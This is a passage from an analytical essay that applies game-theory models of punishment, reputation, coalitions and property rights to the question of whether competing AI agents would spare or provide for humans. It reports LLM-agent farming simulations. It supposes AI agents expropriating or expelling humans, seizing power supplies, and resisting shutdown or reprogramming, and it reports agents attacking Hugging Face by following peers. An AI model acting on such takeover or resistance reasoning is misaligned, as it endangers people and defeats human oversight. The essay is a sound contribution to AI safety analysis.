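Partners could get the same information from other acts that require sacrifice, and a stronger signal can displace a weaker one, as happened in the experiments with punishing and helping. Suppose that 80 of the 100 trustworthy agents and 10 of the 100 exploitative ones help other AI agents, and that within each group, helping them is unrelated to protecting humans. Then 8 trustworthy and 9 exploitative agents protect humans but don't help other agents. Partners who deal with these gain 8 and lose 18. Partners who deal with agents that help other agents but neglect humans gain 48 and lose 18. Partners can therefore choose whom to deal with by whether an agent helps other agents, and ignore how it treats humans.

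However, an exploitative agent may help other agents because it expects favours in return. If 60 of the exploitative agents did so, dealing with everyone who helped fellow agents would gain 80 and lose 120. Partners would then need a signal that exploitative agents had less reason to imitate, and helping those who can't repay could be one. This argument applies to treatment of the powerless in general, which could include animals or obsolete AI systems. Treatment of humans would be an obvious common standard because agents trained on human writing already know a great deal about what people need, but agents could adopt another standard and lose nothing.

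The reply also depends on how powerless humans are. While people can still shut agents down or pay them, even an exploitative agent has good reason to treat people well. As human control weakened, conduct toward humans would reveal more about an agent's trustworthiness, but rewards from humans would become less reliable. Earning other agents' trust might therefore replace human rewards as a reason to treat humans well, provided that agents were already paying attention to how others treated humans.

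### When nearly everyone is trustworthy

If the signal helps trustworthy agents spread, it could stop working. Suppose they grow to 80 per cent of the population, and the same fractions as before protect humans, 40 per cent of the trustworthy and 10 per cent of the exploitative. Of every 100 agents, 48 trustworthy and 18 exploitative ones then don't protect humans. A partner that gains 1 from each trustworthy agent and loses 2 from each exploitative one would gain 48 and lose 36 by dealing with all of them, so it has no reason to turn them away. Agents can then stop protecting humans and keep their partners. In this example, the signal lasts only while trustworthy agents make up less than 75 per cent of the population.

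If partners stop asking for the signal, exploitative agents can prosper until trusting everyone is too risky again. Jordan and colleagues' model can't show whether this process would stabilize, because it holds the proportions of trustworthy and exploitative individuals fixed. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, a similar process led to endless cycles. Discriminators displaced defectors, players who helped everyone gradually spread among the discriminators, and defectors then returned to exploit them. Cooperation was more robust when defectors invaded more often, because the invasions kept indiscriminate helpers from becoming too common.

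If untrustworthy agents keep appearing, AI agents could have a continuing reason to check how potential partners treat humans. Otherwise, protection of humans might lapse for long periods before returning. Humans might not survive such a lapse, even if AI agents could recover from it.

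## Enforcement by other AI agents and the problem of who pays for it

Besides preferring partners that treat humans well, AI agents could penalise agents that harm humans, for example by blocking their accounts, seizing their hardware or cutting off their power, so that neglecting humans would no longer save resources overall. But imposing penalties takes resources too, and an agent that leaves this work to others can use more of its resources to copy itself.

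### How penalties change the payoffs

In the baseline, an agent that neither spares humans nor provides for them saves c. It stops gaining from this once the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it exceeds c. If c is 0.1, a penalty of 0.4 is enough when other agents catch more than a quarter of offenders.

That chance depends on how many agents punish. Let y be the share of agents that preserve humans and also punish those that don't, and let h be the fitness a non-preserver would lose if every other agent punished. A non-preserver's fitness is then 1 − hy, and preserving humans pays when

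hy > c

With h at 0.5 and c at 0.1, this requires punishers to make up more than 20 per cent of the population. Punishers need a larger share to do better than non-preservers, because punishing also lowers their own fitness. Suppose a punisher loses a further 0.1 when all the agents around it are non-preservers, and proportionately less when fewer are. In a population of only punishers and non-preservers, punishers then do better once they exceed a third. A lone punisher has a fitness of about 0.8, against 1 for a non-preserver, so punishing can't spread from a few agents.

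### How punishers lose to agents that never punish

Agents that preserve humans but never punish are second-order free riders, because they follow the norm but leave enforcement to others. Adding them to the population and keeping the same numbers gives these fitness values.

| Population | Punisher | Preserver that never punishes | Non-preserver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% punishers, 1% non-preservers | 0.899 | 0.9 | 0.505 |
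| 20% punishers, 79% free riders, 1% non-preservers | 0.899 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% punishers, 80% free riders, 10% non-preservers | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1% punishers, 1% free riders, 98% non-preservers | 0.802 | 0.9 | 0.995 |

As long as nearly all agents punish non-preservers, non-preservers fare so badly that only new mutations and mistakes keep them in the population. But punishing even a few of them puts punishers at a slight disadvantage to free riders, who don't punish. If non-preservers stay at 1 per cent of the population and there is initially one free rider for every 99 punishers, punishers fall to 20 per cent of the population in about 5,400 generations. The fall would probably be faster, because penalties would weaken as punishers declined, and more non-preservers would survive to be punished.

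During this period 99 per cent of agents still preserve humans, so nothing looks wrong. Once punishers fall below 20 per cent, the expected penalty is smaller than c and non-preservers start to spread. The remaining punishers then have more offenders to punish and fare worst of all. Eventually only non-preservers are left.

As long as no agent neglected humans, punishers and free riders would have equal fitness, and free riders could still become common by chance. If an agent that neglected humans then appeared, few others would punish it.

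### Punishing those who fail to punish

One remedy is to punish free riders as well. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that this can make a norm stable. If most agents punish both violators and agents who fail to punish violators, an agent does best by keeping the norm and helping to enforce it.

Their argument requires only that the penalty exceed what an agent saves by breaking the norm, so the norm need not benefit anyone. Agents could therefore enforce a norm of providing for humans even if they gained nothing from it, but they could equally enforce a norm against doing so. If all agents penalised helping humans by 0.5, a rare preserver would have a fitness of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The penalty could even outweigh repayment by humans. A reward of 0.3 would raise a preserver's fitness to 1.2, but the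 penalty would reduce it to 0.7. A norm against helping would also be easier to maintain, because agents already gain by obeying it when humans offer no reward.

Penalising free riders moves the problem up a level. An agent could punish violators but ignore the free riders to save a little effort. In the example, if one agent in a hundred failed at each level, this saving would fall from about 0.001 to about 0.00001, but not to zero. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules unravels from the top, because nobody penalises an agent for dropping the highest one. Recursive enforcement avoids this with a rule that also applies to itself, under which an agent deals only with partners that keep the norm and apply the same rule to their own partners.

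Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, find an endless chain of punishment coherent but compare it to a mathematical trick. They doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on. Their doubt applies less to AI agents, which might be able to read one another's rules and could check for a self-referring rule in a single step.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd's own solution relies on the tendency to copy whatever most others do. In their model, people learn partly from the most successful individuals and partly from the majority. If x is the share of people with a given behaviour, it changes by

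x(1 − x)[(1 − α) × payoff advantage + α(2x − 1)]

in each round of learning. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people conform, and the payoff advantage is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Conformity favours a behaviour when more than half the group has it.

For conformity to directly sustain cooperation that leaves cooperators worse off, α would have to exceed one half, which Henrich and Boyd consider implausible because no useful new practice could then spread. Sustaining punishment takes far less conformity, because punishers rarely have to act. The required α is roughly the rate of mistaken violations multiplied by the ratio of the punisher's loss to the violator's. If people break the norm by mistake 1 per cent of the time, and punishers lose a fifth as much as the people they punish, α has to be only about 0.002. In groups of 20, each further level of punishment reduces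 the required α to a fifth of its previous value. With enough levels, any conformity at all is therefore sufficient, provided that groups are small and mistakes rare. Once the highest level is stable, it keeps the level below it stable, and so on down to the original norm.

Conformity can also compensate for penalties that are slightly too small. If the penalties equal 90 per cent of what an agent gives up by cooperating, a conformity weight of about 9 per cent makes up the difference.

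AI agents sometimes follow their peers. Chassang discusses an incident in 2026 in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through an improvised message board. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but noted "peers doing it" and continued. Another judged the attack unethical and refused. Conformity strengthens whichever behaviour is already common, so it can entrench neglect of humans as easily as concern for them.

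Conformity also acts only on behaviour that agents learn from one another. If agents instead multiply in proportion to their resources, α is zero and punishers keep losing to free riders. Henrich and Boyd regard conformity as a useful habit because it saves people the effort of working out the best behaviour for every situation, and they regard the punishment it sustains as a harmful side effect. Agents that could easily calculate their own payoffs would have less use for the habit.

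### Withholding help and refusing to deal

Punishment would be easier to sustain if it saved the punisher resources. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models a population in which it does. Group members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Then, in each of several rounds of mutual aid, one randomly chosen member needs help from the others. A type called Shunners contributes and helps only those in good standing. Anyone who did not contribute stays in bad standing for life.

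A Shunner that refuses to help a non-contributor keeps its resources, and the other Shunners don't hold the refusal against it. An agent that contributes and then helps everyone does worse because it also gives resources to non-contributors. Occasional mistakes favour Shunners here by giving them more chances to withhold help, whereas in most models mistakes undermine punishers.

The model can be applied to humans by treating provision for them as the joint project. In a large group that makes few mistakes, non-preservers can't invade if c is less than what an agent gains from mutual aid over its lifetime. For example, if c is 0.1 and an agent gains an average of 0.01 per round after subtracting the help it gives, more than ten rounds are enough. The condition doesn't depend on what the project contributes to the group, so Panchanathan and Boyd point out that shunning could sustain even norms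 that harm the group. This makes shunning one of the few solutions that carry over to gifts to humans.

Shunning's weak point is a type that Panchanathan and Boyd call Reciprocators, which help one another but ignore who contributed to the project. In a simplified version, suppose mutual aid adds 0.5 to an agent's fitness if everyone else provides it, and each type helps only its own members. Shunners gain 0.5x − 0.1 and Reciprocators gain 0.5(1 − x), where x is now the Shunners' share of the population, so Shunners do better only when they exceed 60 per cent. In Panchanathan and Boyd's full model, a few Shunners can't spread among Reciprocators unless agents meet their own kind far more often than they would by chance. They suggest ways a population might still switch to shunning, but these favour norms that benefit the group on balance, and providing for humans doesn't benefit the group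 at all.

*Human cooperation*, a comment in the journal that published the model, questions whether the model solves the free-rider problem. The model also assumes that every member knows what all the others have done, and it doesn't cover disagreements about who helped whom.

Refusing to trade with non-preservers works in a similar way, but the refuser loses a deal if it can't find another partner. Suppose an agent that turns away a non-preserver gets one more random draw, and has no deal if it draws another non-preserver. It loses only 1 per cent of its trade when 90 per cent of agents are preservers, but 81 per cent when only 10 per cent are. An agent that preserves humans but trades with everyone avoids even the smaller loss, so it is again a second-order free rider.

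Excluding others can also benefit the agents who do it. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* distinguishes fining defectors from preventing them from sharing in what the group produces. If a group has a fixed supply of power and expels a tenth of its members, the rest have 11 per cent more each. That gain would be reason enough for agents to exclude non-preservers. But they would gain just as much by excluding preservers, so the gain alone would not determine which norm they enforced. In Bowles and Gintis, *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, members care which norm their group enforces by ostracism because they benefit when other members follow it. AI agents would not benefit in this way from a norm that served only humans.

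### Shared funds and coordinated punishment

Groups can also pay for enforcement in advance, as people do when they fund a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares such a fund with punishment by individuals. A fund uses up resources even when there is nobody to punish, but it exposes free riders. When individuals do the punishing and nobody breaks the norm, an agent that would never punish looks the same as one that would. If there is a fund, the others can see immediately which agents haven't paid into it and penalise them before any violation occurs.

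Sigmund and colleagues solve exactly the limiting case in which players copy whoever earns more and random switches of strategy are very rare. If the fund penalises both those who withhold from the joint project and those who don't pay into the fund, its contributors take over the population. If it penalises only those who withhold from the joint project, its contributors make up a seventh of the population in the long run.

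Both results require that players can stay out of the project and that contributing leaves them better off than staying out. In one example, a player earns 1 by staying out and 1.3 if everyone contributes to both the project and the fund. When participation is compulsory, free riders take over even if the fund penalises them. A project that benefits only humans would fail the second requirement, because every agent would do better by staying out.

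AI agents could get around this by attaching the norm to a project that benefits its members. Suppose an association of agents brings each member 0.3 in extra trade, and requires each to contribute 0.1 for humans and 0.02 for enforcement. Joining leaves an agent 0.18 better off. However, a rival association with the same trade and enforcement but no duty to humans would leave it 0.28 better off. The norm could survive only if agents found it hard to set up such a rival or move to it.

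Punishers can instead wait until they have enough support. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), individuals live in groups of 18 and can signal, at some loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish. They punish only if enough others have signalled too. Punishers also lose less by acting together, with four each losing a sixteenth of what one would lose alone.

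Rare punishers therefore lose little more than the effort of signalling. They can spread from small numbers if cooperation produces four times what cooperators give up, group members are about as closely related as in human foraging groups, and each punisher waits for one to three others before punishing. Free riders don't displace them, because some groups have exactly as many punishers as they need. If one of these punishers stopped, cooperation would collapse and that punisher would lose its share of the benefits.

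When humans are the only beneficiaries, this incentive is reversed. If a punisher stopped punishing and its group abandoned humans as a result, the punisher would save c as well as the resources it had used to punish. Coordination could reduce the resources AI agents need for enforcement, but it wouldn't give them a reason to enforce the norm. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that modest punishment can recruit a lot of cooperation, but its argument faces the same difficulty because the punishers it considers share in what the group achieves.

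People can learn to coordinate in this way. In Baum and Richerson's *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), successive groups of ten undergraduates played a public goods game in which punishment was more effective when more players joined in. Each group passed on written advice or some of its members to the next, and later groups coordinated their punishment better. Here too, the players gained from the contributions they enforced.

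### Why competition between groups does not help

Among people, the advantage that cooperative groups have over rival groups can make up for what punishers lose (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003, *The evolution of altruistic punishment*). Even a modest advantage can be enough, because when most members of a group punish, violations are rare and punishers do only slightly worse than those who leave the punishing to others.

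Providing for humans instead slows a group's growth. With c at 0.1, a rival group of non-preservers that starts at the same size is twice as large after about seven generations. Better enforcement widens this gap because more members then give resources away. Henrich and Boyd expect cooperative norms to spread between groups because people copy members of successful neighbouring groups, but agents that did this would copy the non-preservers.

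Humans could change this by rewarding whole groups. Suppose people gave an extra 0.15 to every member of any group that reliably provided for them. A group of preservers would then average 1.05, while a group of non-preservers would still average 1. A non-preserver inside the rewarded group would have 1.15, so the group would still need enforcement. But provision for humans would then be an ordinary public good, and both coordinated punishment and competition between groups could help sustain it. People would also only have to identify which groups had helped, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model they must identify which individual agents had.

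### Rules with no direct benefit

Human societies enforce many rules that seem to benefit nobody, such as rules about dress or food. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules" and argue that they can help a group hold together. In their model, agents decide whether to stay in a group without knowing how many members punish violations, and staying is worthwhile only if enough do. Silly rules give agents more chances to see whether others enforce norms. In simulations, groups with silly rules and enough punishers were more robust when members became less confident that others would enforce norms. If a group had too few punishers, silly rules helped members find out sooner, so they could leave.

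Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested a related idea with agents that learned by trial and error. The agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent so that others could punish it, and agents learned to avoid the poison better than without the rule. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved their results further because it gave them more practice at punishing. Agents learned to obey rules only after others had learned to enforce them.

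These findings suggest that AI agents might maintain a norm about humans that was useless to them in itself, if it helped them learn or test enforcement of norms they needed. But the experiment leaves open who would bear the burden of enforcement, because its designers rewarded agents for punishing marked offenders. A silly rule also has to demand little of the agents that follow it. With c at 0.1, agents could get the same practice from a less demanding rule about message format.

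Sparing Earth might require agents to give up relatively little once they could collect most of the Sun's output. But agents learn about enforcement by seeing violations and their consequences. Breaking a taboo on a harmless berry hurts nobody, whereas a single violation of a rule to spare Earth could kill everyone on it.

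## Whether strong agents would protect the weak to protect themselves

AI agents gain little from enforcing a rule that benefits only humans, but they would gain more if the rule also protected them. Laws against killing and theft might do this, since an agent that is strong today may later face a stronger one. If seizing human property made everyone's property less secure, agents might leave humans alone out of self-interest.

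This argument concerns sparing. Agents would not have to provide anything, because people who owned land or shares could buy what they needed.

### Shared law and the fear of being next

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that shared law matters more than shared values. He traces the fear of robots with different values to our ancestors' fear of strangers. People have since learned to keep the peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work as long as both sides are similar enough to use them. Hanson compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. He expects machines to respect human property if they keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves.

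In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why strong agents might keep a single law that protects both themselves and the weak. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing.

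Assadi develops the argument in episode 48 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan. He cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917, after which industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing things. Filan objects that agents would lose no output by expropriating humans who produced nothing. The argument then depends on whether agents would see the expropriation of such humans as a threat to themselves.

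### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their argument on trade rather than precedent. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals differ from the developer's, the developer has reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system has reason to resist. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks although both would be better off at peace.

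One proposal would give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because after an attack nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, and the prospect of many future deals can be worth more than a victory. Peace then becomes each side's best choice if it expects the other side to remain peaceful. Attacking is still better for a side that expects an attack, so the two sides also need to trust each other's intentions.

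Salib and Goldstein illustrate the waste of war with a conflict that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. When one side is much stronger, the weaker side can keep less. If AI agents had a 99 per cent chance of winning the same war, they would expect 79.2 per cent, and would prefer peace only if humans held less than 20.8 per cent. If the war destroyed only 1 per cent of resources, that limit would fall to about 2 per cent.

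Trade could continue even if AIs were better than humans at every task. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people can do the work without using chips. But an AI short of energy would do the work itself, since people would use more energy to do the same job. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They also oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because an AI that coordinated with many copies of itself might no longer need peace with humans. Their proposal therefore works best where humans still limit the copying that selection depends on.

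### One law for agents and another for humans

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument from precedent in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many competing AIs. Even if there are, they expect the AIs to respect one another's property and ignore ours. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he would steal from his neighbours. Two AIs could likewise recognise each other's claims without pretending that much weaker creatures own most of the Earth.

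They add that two AIs might not need to judge each other by past behaviour, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to verify, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent them. Humans could not join such an agreement, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. The University of Oxford's announcement of the lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) similarly suggests that people value the rule of law partly because they are biased and find it hard to coordinate, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

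Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate this well. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the networks themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also argues that people don't usually lose their property because they are worse at coordinating. For example, Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

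But courts and police protect the ice cream seller, and Assadi recognises that expropriation is more likely between groups that share no legal system. The clearest case he knows in which taking everything may have been rational is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British colonists found no authority to negotiate with. He therefore expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI gradually join the existing economy than if a powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts them.

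### When a smaller coalition would break down

Even without precedent, agents might spare humans because they need humans as a counterweight to other agents. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) presents a model that can test this. In its majority-rule version, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, who then lose everything and have no further say. The remaining members can then expel one another by the same rule, and any promise to refrain is non-binding. Members divide the available resources in proportion to their power, and they look ahead before they act.

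A coalition is stable if it contains no smaller stable coalition with more than half of its power. A one-member coalition is therefore stable, but a coalition of two members with unequal power is not, because the stronger member can expel the weaker. If several stable coalitions could take control, the one with the least total power prevails, because its members get the largest shares.

Suppose two agents have powers of 3 and 4, and humans act together with a power of 2. The total is 9, so a coalition needs more than 4.5 to take control. No single member has that much, but every pair does. The two agents could expel the humans, but the stronger agent would then have 4 of the remaining 7 and could expel the weaker one. In the other two pairs, the stronger member could also expel the weaker one afterward. The weaker member of each pair therefore has reason not to join, so nobody is expelled.

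The weaker agent protects the humans here because it would be expelled next. If it didn't look ahead, it might help expel them to raise its own share from 33 to 43 per cent, and then lose all of it. Selection would remove agents that made this mistake, but only after the humans had been expelled.

If the humans' power is below 1, the stronger agent has more than half of the total and takes everything. With two agents, humans therefore need more power than the gap between the two agents' power. Growth can widen that gap even if both agents grow at the same rate. If both grow by 10 per cent a generation while human power stays at 2, the stronger agent can take everything after eight generations.

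A third agent changes the result. Agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 form a stable coalition, because none of them has more than half of the total of 12 and every pair would break down. The three agents could therefore drop humans with a power of 1 without endangering one another, but the definitions don't imply that they would. At a power of exactly 1, the humans and the agent with power 3 together equal the agent with power 4. The paper's main results assume that no two coalitions have equal power, so it is clearer to consider values just below and just above 1.

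| Agents' powers | Humans' power | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 2 | Everyone |
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 | The agent with power 4 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.9 | All three agents |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1.1 | The humans and the agents with powers 3 and 4 |

In the last case, the two weaker agents do better by keeping the humans and expelling the strongest agent. The humans have just enough power to stop either agent from taking over afterwards. The agent with power 3 gets 37 per cent of the resources in this coalition, compared with 25 per cent in a coalition of the three agents. Applied literally, the definitions give the same outcome when the humans' power is exactly 1. The three agents could then safely drop the humans, but the two weaker ones would still do better by keeping them and expelling the strongest.

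Weakness alone therefore does not protect humans. They survive only if removing them would upset the balance among the remaining agents. This condition is hard to meet because, as Acemoglu and colleagues prove, adding one member to a stable coalition under majority rule always makes it unstable. If the agents would be stable without humans and together have more power than the humans, they can expel them without setting off further expulsions.

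Agents that trusted one another more would need humans less as a counterweight. Suppose the agents with powers of 3 and 4 agreed that expulsion required more than 60 per cent of the total power. If humans have a power of 2, the two agents together have 78 per cent, enough to expel the humans. The stronger agent would then have 57 per cent of the remaining power, which is not enough to expel the weaker one under the new rule, so both agents could expel the humans safely. A binding promise between the agents would have the same effect, as Yudkowsky and Soares's reply suggests.

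### Uncertainty about future rank

In this model, members know one another's power, which never changes, whereas Assadi's argument depends on agents not knowing how they will rank later. In the interview with Filan, Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If the stronger kinds seize human property, A agents may fear that they are next. Filan replies that the others could expropriate only those who produce nothing, and A agents still work. Assadi answers that A agents will eventually become obsolete too, and will then be living on their savings as the humans were.

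As a rough calculation, suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, and agents would divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each agent would become about 1 per cent richer. If property is otherwise secure, an agent would lose on average if the seizure created more than a 1 per cent chance that it would later lose everything. More generally, seizure is a loss on average only if this risk exceeds the share of wealth seized. Humans might therefore be safer once they owned relatively little. But agents could also seize the savings of obsolete agents. If these and human property made up 30 per cent of all wealth, the risk would have to exceed 30 per cent.

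An agent that expected to always be among the strongest would have no such fear. Filan imagines such agents doing 60 per cent of all work, weaker agents doing the other 40 per cent, and humans doing none. Assadi suggests that the weaker agents might strike or demand higher wages if the strongest expropriated humans. Filan points out that the strongest could kill them and run more copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi replies that the weaker agents could wreck the hardware first, and that small models may always be better suited to some simple jobs.

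A succession of ever stronger agents could extend the protection, because no agent would remain the strongest. Each generation might spare weaker ones in the hope that the next would do the same. But if agents knew which generation would be last, that generation would have no reason to spare anyone. The generation before it would expect to lose everything whatever it did, so it would have no reason either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation. Restraint therefore requires each generation to think that a stronger one may follow. Filan notes that AI might eventually reach physical limits, but Assadi thinks changing social conditions could still make the best agents obsolete.

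Successors would also have to care how earlier agents had behaved. Filan points out that people kill pigs without worrying that AI might treat people the same way. Assadi replies that pigs don't follow any norm against killing, and that most people have never considered how AI might judge them, whereas AIs will know that stronger ones are coming. But most people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan's impression is that most of them aren't vegetarians. Stronger agents might also treat the expropriation of humans as a precedent only for expropriating humans.

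Even a precedent that endangered every agent would not necessarily give preservers a selective advantage. Suppose some agents seize human property and become 1 per cent richer, and the precedent gives every agent, including those that took nothing, a 5 per cent chance of later losing everything. All agents are then worse off on average than if nobody had taken anything, but those that seized property still have 1 per cent more than those that didn't. A large coalition deciding jointly might refrain because of the danger. Among many small lineages, selection would favour the ones that took the property, unless later agents punished them in particular or held their reputation against them.

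## A model in which agents trade only with those who share with humans

Exclusion from trade is a much heavier penalty when no agent can produce anything alone. In Chassang's farming game, a barley farm needs a hops farm to make beer, so a farm without trading partners has nothing to invest in expansion, however little it gives to humans. People in the game cannot reward farms or switch them off, so only other farms can sustain the norm.

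### How a round works

Every farm first plants a seed and harvests barley or hops. Each barley farm is then paired at random with a hops farm. The two see each other's principles, and each accepts or refuses the trade. If both accept, each makes beer in proportion to its own harvest; otherwise, neither makes any. Finally, each farm divides its beer between humans and expansion.

A selfish farm that loses its partners leaves behind fewer farms with its principles. It doesn't learn to share, and the farms don't plan ahead or fear exclusion.

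In the mathematical version, Chassang sets every harvest to 1 and treats each principle as either on or off. A sharing farm's fitness is (1 − c) times the proportion of its trades that go through. The examples below use c = 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

### Why a chain of rules unravels from the top

| Type | Shares with humans | Refuses to trade with |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish farm | No | Nobody |
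| Unconditional sharer | Yes | Nobody |
| Enforcer | Yes | Farms that don't share |
| Second-order enforcer | Yes | Farms that don't share, and farms that would trade with them |

The chain can continue, with each further type also refusing partners that lack the rule before its own.

Suppose every farm is a second-order enforcer. All trades go through, and each farm has a fitness of 0.5. If one farm drops its second-order rule and becomes an ordinary enforcer, it still shares and refuses selfish farms. Its partners check nothing else, so its fitness is also 0.5. It gains an advantage once there are any unconditional sharers, because second-order enforcers refuse to trade with them. If 1 per cent of farms are unconditional sharers, second-order enforcers have a fitness of 0.495, while ordinary enforcers stay at 0.5.

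Once ordinary enforcers have taken over, no farm checks whether its partners refuse selfish farms, so the rule against trading with selfish farms can disappear too. This leaves unconditional sharers, who don't check whether their partners share, so a farm that stops sharing doubles its fitness from 0.5 to 1. Chassang's proof for longer chains works the same way, because a mutant without the highest rule never does worse than the farms that keep it.

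The proof doesn't establish how fast the unravelling happens. It may be slow at the top, because only chance removes a rule while there is nobody to refuse. But selfish farms can start to spread before the enforcers are gone. They lose only their trades with enforcers, so they do better than unconditional sharers once enforcers make up less than a fraction c of the population, which is half when c is 0.5 and a tenth when c is 0.1.

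A population of only selfish farms, by contrast, is stable, because a farm that starts sharing halves its fitness and a farm that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

### A rule that applies to itself

A recursive enforcer refuses to trade with any partner that has dropped even one of the rules. A second-order free rider therefore loses its partners, just as a selfish farm does.

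If 1 per cent of farms are mutants with weaker principles, they can trade only with one another, so their fitness is at most 0.01. Recursive enforcers have a fitness of 0.495. Chassang proves that recursive enforcers do better whenever the mutants' share of the population is below

(1 − c) / (2 − c)

This is a third when c is 0.5 and about 47 per cent when c is 0.1. Providing for humans can therefore resist invasion by rare mutants even though it does not benefit the farms.

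Like punishment, recursive enforcement could protect a norm against sharing with humans even more easily than a norm of sharing. Selfish farms that refused to trade with anyone who shared would keep all their beer, and mutants would do better only if they made up more than half the population.

Recursive enforcement also can't spread from a few farms, because a lone enforcer among selfish farms refuses every partner and makes no beer. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) finds that exclusion can avoid this problem when cooperators shut free riders out of a shared benefit, even if excluding them takes effort and sometimes fails. But the farms have no common harvest to divide among fewer members. Each refusal leaves two farms without beer, so developers would have to install the norm in most farms from the start.

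### Three constitutions in simulation

Chassang then tested the rules with language-model agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for every decision. Each run began with 50 barley farms and 50 hops farms under one constitution and lasted 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them. He did ten runs for each starting constitution.

The unconditional sharers had only the two rules about sharing and rotten seeds. The enforcers had a third rule, to refuse partners that did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent. The recursive enforcers had a fourth, to refuse partners that were not selective about their own partners or did not require those partners to be selective too.

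| Average per run | Unconditional sharers | Enforcers | Recursive enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment share (humans' share of the beer) | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% |
| Beer reaching humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 |
| Beer invested in expansion | 14,645 | 12,376 | 9,562 |
| Successful trades | 99% | 92% | 76% |

Enforcement raised the amount of beer reaching humans by 44 per cent. The recursive rule raised humans' share further, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. But the recursive rule hardly changed the amount humans received. Harvests were nearly identical in all three cases, but recursive enforcers refused so many trades that they made 17 per cent less beer than ordinary enforcers.

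No constitution preserved sharing for the whole run. Among ordinary enforcers, sharing declined gradually to the level of the unconditional sharers. Among recursive enforcers, it lasted longer but fell more steeply once selfish farms had become established. Between rounds 80 and 100, humans received an average of about 6 per cent of the beer under all three constitutions. Farms kept refusing trades after they had mostly stopped sharing, so a considerable part of the harvest still went to waste.

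The collapse of recursive enforcement in the simulation doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers a few mutants that enter once, while in the simulation new mutants appeared every round. Chassang proposes a conditional rule to cope with repeated mutation.

The written rules were also looser than the mathematical ones. Enforcers promised humans at least 50 per cent but accepted partners that promised 40. A farm that cut the humans' share from 50 to 40 per cent could therefore keep all its partners and invest 20 per cent more.

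### How much of the decay was selection

A farm's only memory was its constitution, which could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each. Farms had to fit any rules about humans into the same space as their notes on which seeds gave the best harvests. These notes were valuable to a whole lineage, because the best seed yielded five times as much as the worst edible one and new farms usually inherited their parents' seed yields.

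Each round, the random rewriting replaced one of the ten slots in about a quarter of the farms, using only the latest results. Any particular rule therefore had about a 2.5 per cent chance of being overwritten per round. Suppose the replacement never mentioned humans, and farms shared exactly half their beer until they lost the sharing rule and none afterwards. Without any selection, half the farms would lose the rule within about 27 rounds, and humans would receive about 18 per cent of the beer over the whole run and 5 per cent in rounds 80 to 100. Unconditional sharers actually gave humans 13.9 per cent and about 6 per cent, so rewriting alone could account for most of the decline in their sharing.

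The enforcers faced the same rewriting and shared more, which suggests that their trading rules helped. But they also started with more rules that mentioned humans. A farm that lost its promise to share still had a rule about partners that shared, which may have prompted the language model to share more.

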